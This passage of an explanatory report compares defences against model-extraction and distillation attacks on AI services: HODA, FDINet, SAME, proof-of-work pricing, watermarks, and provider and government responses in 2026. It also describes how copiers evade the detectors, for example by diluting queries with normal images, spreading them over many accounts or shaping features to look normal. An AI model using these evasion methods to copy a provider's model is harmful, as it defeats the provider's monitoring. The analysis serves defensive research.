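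$$\phi(x)=\min\{h:\ c_h(x)=c_{h+1}(x)=\dots=c_{10}(x)\}.$$

If the snapshots predict "cat", then "dog", then "cat" nine times, the label stays the same from the third snapshot on. Counting starts at zero, so the hardness is 2.

Most CIFAR-10 test images are easy for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but few of the images that copiers send are. HODA counts how many of a user's queries fall at each level of hardness and compares that histogram, $H_u$, with the histogram for normal images, $H_n$:

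$$D = 1-\mathrm{corr}(H_u,H_n).$$

The distance is 0 when the two have the same shape. The provider sets the alarm threshold by drawing 40,000 random batches of normal images and taking the largest distance among them, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 honest users and 10,000 copiers for each of four attacks. Two of the attacks alter a few real images, as Papernot and colleagues did, and two send photographs from other collections, as in *Knockoff Nets*. After 100 queries, HODA detected every copier of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers and flagged 0.02% of honest users. An older detector, PRADA, which uses the distances between a user's queries, caught fewer than 5% of the *Knockoff Nets* copiers of the CIFAR-10 classifier even after 500 queries.

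A hundred queries are too few to make a useful copy of most classifiers, so an alarm at that point would come in time. But the honest users in this test were unusually uniform, because all of them sent random selections from the same 6,000 CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 test images. A real customer might send only cats, or only blurred pictures from an old phone, and their histogram could be quite different.

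Copiers can also hide unusual images among normal ones. If nine in ten queries are normal, the copier needs ten queries for each useful answer. HODA still detected most of these copiers after more queries, but *Knockoff Nets* copiers of the CIFAR-10 classifier often went undetected even after 4,000.

### FDINet: distance from typical images

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, look inside the provider's model instead. For each class, the provider picks 20 to 100 training images that the model classifies very confidently, called anchors. When a query arrives, the provider compares its internal features with those of the anchors for the predicted class. With $h^l$ for the features at layer $l$ and $a_j$ for anchor $j$, the measurements are

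$$I_j^l=\lVert h^l(x)-h^l(a_j)\rVert.$$

Five layers and 100 anchors give 500 distances per query. A small classifier uses these to label the query normal or suspicious, and the provider raises an alarm if too many queries in a batch are suspicious.

With batches of 50 queries, FDINet detected 80% to 100% of batches from six attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier and wrongly flagged 1.7% to 4.1% of honest batches. It did worst against copiers who used CINIC-10, which overlaps with CIFAR-10. On classifiers for traffic signs, faces and skin cancer, it detected 84% to 100% of attack batches and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of honest ones.

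These results probably overstate how well the detector works. Its small classifier needs examples of suspicious images, and for three of the four tasks these came from the same collection that some of the copiers used, though the images were different. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in their criticism of an earlier detector.

Yao and colleagues also estimated how many normal images a copier would have to add to avoid detection. The total would rise to between 2.5 and 5.8 times the original 50,000 queries, depending on the attack and the task. At $2 per thousand queries, this would raise the bill from $100 to between $250 and $580. In another test, copiers who had some of the provider's training images to imitate altered their own images to make the features look normal. This cut detection of *Knockoff Nets* on CIFAR-10 from 80% to as little as 32%.

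A copier can also split the queries among several accounts. FDINet is designed to detect this by comparing the feature distances of pairs of accounts, and it classified more than 91% of pairs correctly. But each account in that test sent 50,000 queries, which is enough to make a whole copy from one account. A copier who spreads queries to stay unnoticed would send far fewer from each account.

### SAME: reconstructing each query

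*SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores every query separately, which avoids the problem of multiple accounts. The provider trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, on its own training images with parts hidden. The network should rebuild pictures similar to those images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

This doesn't catch normal images with small alterations, because the autoencoder rebuilds those well too. The provider therefore trains a second classifier $s$ on rebuilt pictures and checks whether it agrees with the original model $f$. If $\hat x$ is the rebuilt version of $x$, the suspicion score is

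$$S(x)=\alpha\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\lVert f(x)-s(\hat x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of each part.

The next table compares the three detectors. For SAME, the researchers fixed the detection rate at 95% and measured false alarms, so its figures are for single queries, not users or batches. The ranges cover different attacks and, for SAME, two query budgets.

| Detector and task | Queries examined together | Detected | False alarms |
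|---|---|---|---|
| HODA, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 99.7% to 100% | 0.02% |
| HODA, CIFAR-100 | 50 | 89.1% to 100% | 0.02% |
| HODA, both tasks | 100 | 100% | 0.02% |
| FDINet, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 80.3% to 100% | 1.7% to 4.1% |
| FDINet, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 90% to 100% | 0% |
| SAME, MNIST | 1 | 95% | 0% to 28.5% |
| SAME, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 95% | 8.0% to 58.2% |

SAME usually did better than the two other single-query detectors it was compared with, but on CIFAR-10 it raises false alarms far too often for a provider to reject every flagged query. The CIFAR-10 results used here come from the paper's table and are worse than those given in its text.

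### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

Suppose a service has 100,000 customers, and 100 of them are copiers. A detector that catches 89.9% of copiers and flags 4.1% of honest users, as FDINet did for one attack on CIFAR-10, would flag 90 copiers and about 4,096 honest customers. Only 2% of the flagged accounts would belong to copiers. In general, if a share $\pi$ of users are copiers, the detector catches a share $d$ of them and it flags a share $f$ of honest users, then

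$$P(\text{copier}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

At its published rates, HODA would do much better, flagging 100 copiers and 20 honest customers, so 83% of its alarms would be correct. If only 10 of the 100,000 customers were copiers, it would flag two honest customers for every copier.

The test also runs many times on a regular customer's queries. If the batches are independent and each batch of 50 has a 4.1% false-alarm rate, an honest customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 57% chance of at least one false alarm.

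FDINet's 0% false-alarm rate with batches of 500 queries doesn't rule out a true rate of a few percent. The percentages at that batch size are all whole numbers, which suggests that each test used about 100 batches. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would show no false alarms in 100 batches about one time in twenty.

Xie and colleagues tested SAME with different shares of malicious queries. When these made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 traffic, catching 95% of them meant also flagging 61.2% of the honest queries. Out of 10,000 queries, that means flagging 95 malicious ones and about 6,059 honest ones. They suggest using SAME's score to decide how much extra work a user must do, which, on this evidence, seems more sensible than a ban.

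### Would these detectors notice blended images?

None of the attacks in the main tests of HODA, FDINet or SAME sends blended images, so we can only predict how these defences would handle such images from their designs.

HODA should flag most blends as suspicious, because an image that is half horse and half ship lies between two classes and its label is likely to change from one snapshot to the next. Active Mixup makes detection more likely by choosing the blends on which the surrogate is least confident. In its main CIFAR-10 test, about 95% of the queries were blends, so the original photographs would do little to hide them. But the copier sends those photographs first, so the provider would have to keep checking beyond the first 100 queries, which would show nothing unusual.

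FDINet should also react to even blends, because their features probably lie some distance from both classes' anchors. It might not detect a blend that is 90% horse and 10% another class.

SAME is harder to predict, because a blend could be easier to rebuild than its originals. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilt a blend as the same blend of the two rebuilt originals, and its errors on the originals were unrelated and had the same average squared size $E$. The squared error on the blend would then be

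$$\big(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big)E,$$

which is only half of $E$ at λ = 0.5. Real autoencoders don't combine images this neatly, but the first part of the score might still miss blends. The second part should help, since two classifiers are more likely to disagree about an image between classes.

A provider that trained its own model on blended images might find blended queries harder to detect, because they would resemble its training data. None of the detectors can identify blending that happens after the queries, as in MixMatch, because the provider receives only ordinary photographs.

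### Calibrated proof of work

Dziedzic and colleagues propose making queries require more computing time instead of blocking them. The user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it can read an answer, and the puzzles get harder as the user's queries reveal more about the provider's model.

The puzzle comes from a system called HashCash. The provider sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for an ending to add so that a hash function scrambles the whole string into a binary number starting with $k$ zeros. The computer can only find this ending by guessing, which takes $2^k$ tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The provider can check the solution with a single calculation.

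To estimate how much an answer reveals, the provider trains between 50 and 250 separate models on its data and lets them vote on each query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any particular training example and counts as revealing little. Disagreement raises the cost. The provider adds up a user's costs and compares the total with what an honest user would have reached after the same number of queries. If the gap is $x$, the time the puzzle should take grows as

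$$T(x)=1.0075^{x},$$

so it doubles with every 93 units of extra cost.

The table shows how many times longer each user needed to get all the answers with the puzzles than without them.

| User | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Copier using MixMatch | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Copier using altered real images | 1.24 | 7.7 | 1.35 |
| Copier using *Knockoff Nets* | 289 | 40 | 161 |
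| Copier using generated images | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The defence hardly affects honest users and leaves every answer unchanged, but it adds little delay for the most effective copier. This copier, which used MixMatch, had suitable images and needed few queries, so collecting the answers for a 91.7% accurate copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier took 163 seconds instead of 132. In this experiment, an honest user is someone who sends random images of the right kind. Surrogates trained on that user's answers reached 98.4% accuracy on MNIST and 95.6% on SVHN.

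Even the large increases in copying time may not deter a determined thief. A *Knockoff Nets* copier who sent 30,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 classifier needed 24 hours on an ordinary computer instead of eight minutes, but still got a copy with 88.7% fidelity. The copier who used generated images needed 34 days instead of about four, but could divide the puzzles among several machines.

Honest customers with unusual images could also have to do more computation, because the amount required depends on how unusual their queries are, not on what they do with the answers. Someone might also keep each account's total low by opening many accounts. To prevent this, Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the required computation for each query separately, but they did not test the idea.

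### Watermarks and dataset inference

A provider that fails to prevent copying may still want to prove that a rival's model is a copy. A watermark, which is a secret pattern in the provider's model's behaviour, can help. For example, the provider might train its classifier to give chosen wrong labels to 50 secret images. If there are ten classes and an unrelated model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each secret label, it would match about five of them, and the odds of it matching 25 or more would be about one in a trillion. A suspect model that matched that many almost certainly learned from the provider's model.

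The difficulty is getting the watermark into the copy. A copier who never sends images like the secret ones may never receive the odd answers, in which case the surrogate won't learn them. Later designs tie the watermark more closely to the main task so that it is harder to lose or remove. A provider can also add a watermark while answering queries, by giving wrong labels to a few of them and recording which ones. MixMatch might weaken that kind of watermark, because it tends to pull a few odd labels towards the class of similar images.

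Dataset inference tests whether a suspect model treats the provider's private training images differently from comparable new ones, and it needs no planted pattern. A classifier usually separates its own training images from other classes more clearly than it separates new images, and a surrogate can inherit some of this difference. A positive result suggests that the suspect model contains knowledge from the private data, but doesn't show whether the model's owner queried the service or stole the data.

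The test can also wrongly implicate a competitor who independently trained on very similar images, because their model may show much the same difference. A copier can hide the difference by training the surrogate further, which changes its boundaries. If Mixup reduces memorisation in the provider's model, it could also shrink the difference that the test measures.

Dziedzic and colleagues point out that both methods require at least partial access to the suspect model. The methods may therefore help against a thief who sells a rival service, but they can't help against someone who keeps the copy private and uses it to look for inputs that fool the provider's model.

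### What providers said they were doing in 2026

The best-documented recent disputes concern language models. These disputes are relevant to image and sentiment classifiers only by analogy, because a page of text reveals far more than a class label does, and a series of similar prompts looks different from a series of photographs. Checks on accounts and payments would work much the same way for either kind of service.

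Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China. It described traffic with repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying queries with unrelated customers' requests, much like the copiers in the HODA and FDINet tests who hid their queries among normal images.

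In response, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to spot suspicious traffic and tools to find accounts acting together. It also said it had tightened checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, and was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The announcement gives no false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't judge how many honest customers these measures affect.

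In September 2026, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which does not appear in their final answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help build or improve another. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, strengthened its sign-up controls and expanded its monitoring.

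That is about four requests per user. HODA and FDINet needed 50 to 100 queries from one source for their best-known results, so they would have had too few queries per user to match those results unless the provider first grouped the accounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI also shared its findings with government and through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

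OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Tom's Hardware adds that the attempts did not necessarily succeed, and that Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

That month, three US agencies made broader accusations in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory recommends watching for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and sharing information between model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. It also advises companies to alter their answers subtly when they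 suspect distillation. If the false-alarm rate is high, many honest customers could get worse answers without knowing it.

The advisory accepts that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique but objects to unauthorised extraction on an industrial scale. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used method, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions.

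The Reuters report *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, published by NDTV, says that distillation is not illegal and can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. It also describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for one of Alibaba's models. Monitoring for huge volumes of traffic would be unlikely to detect such a small project.
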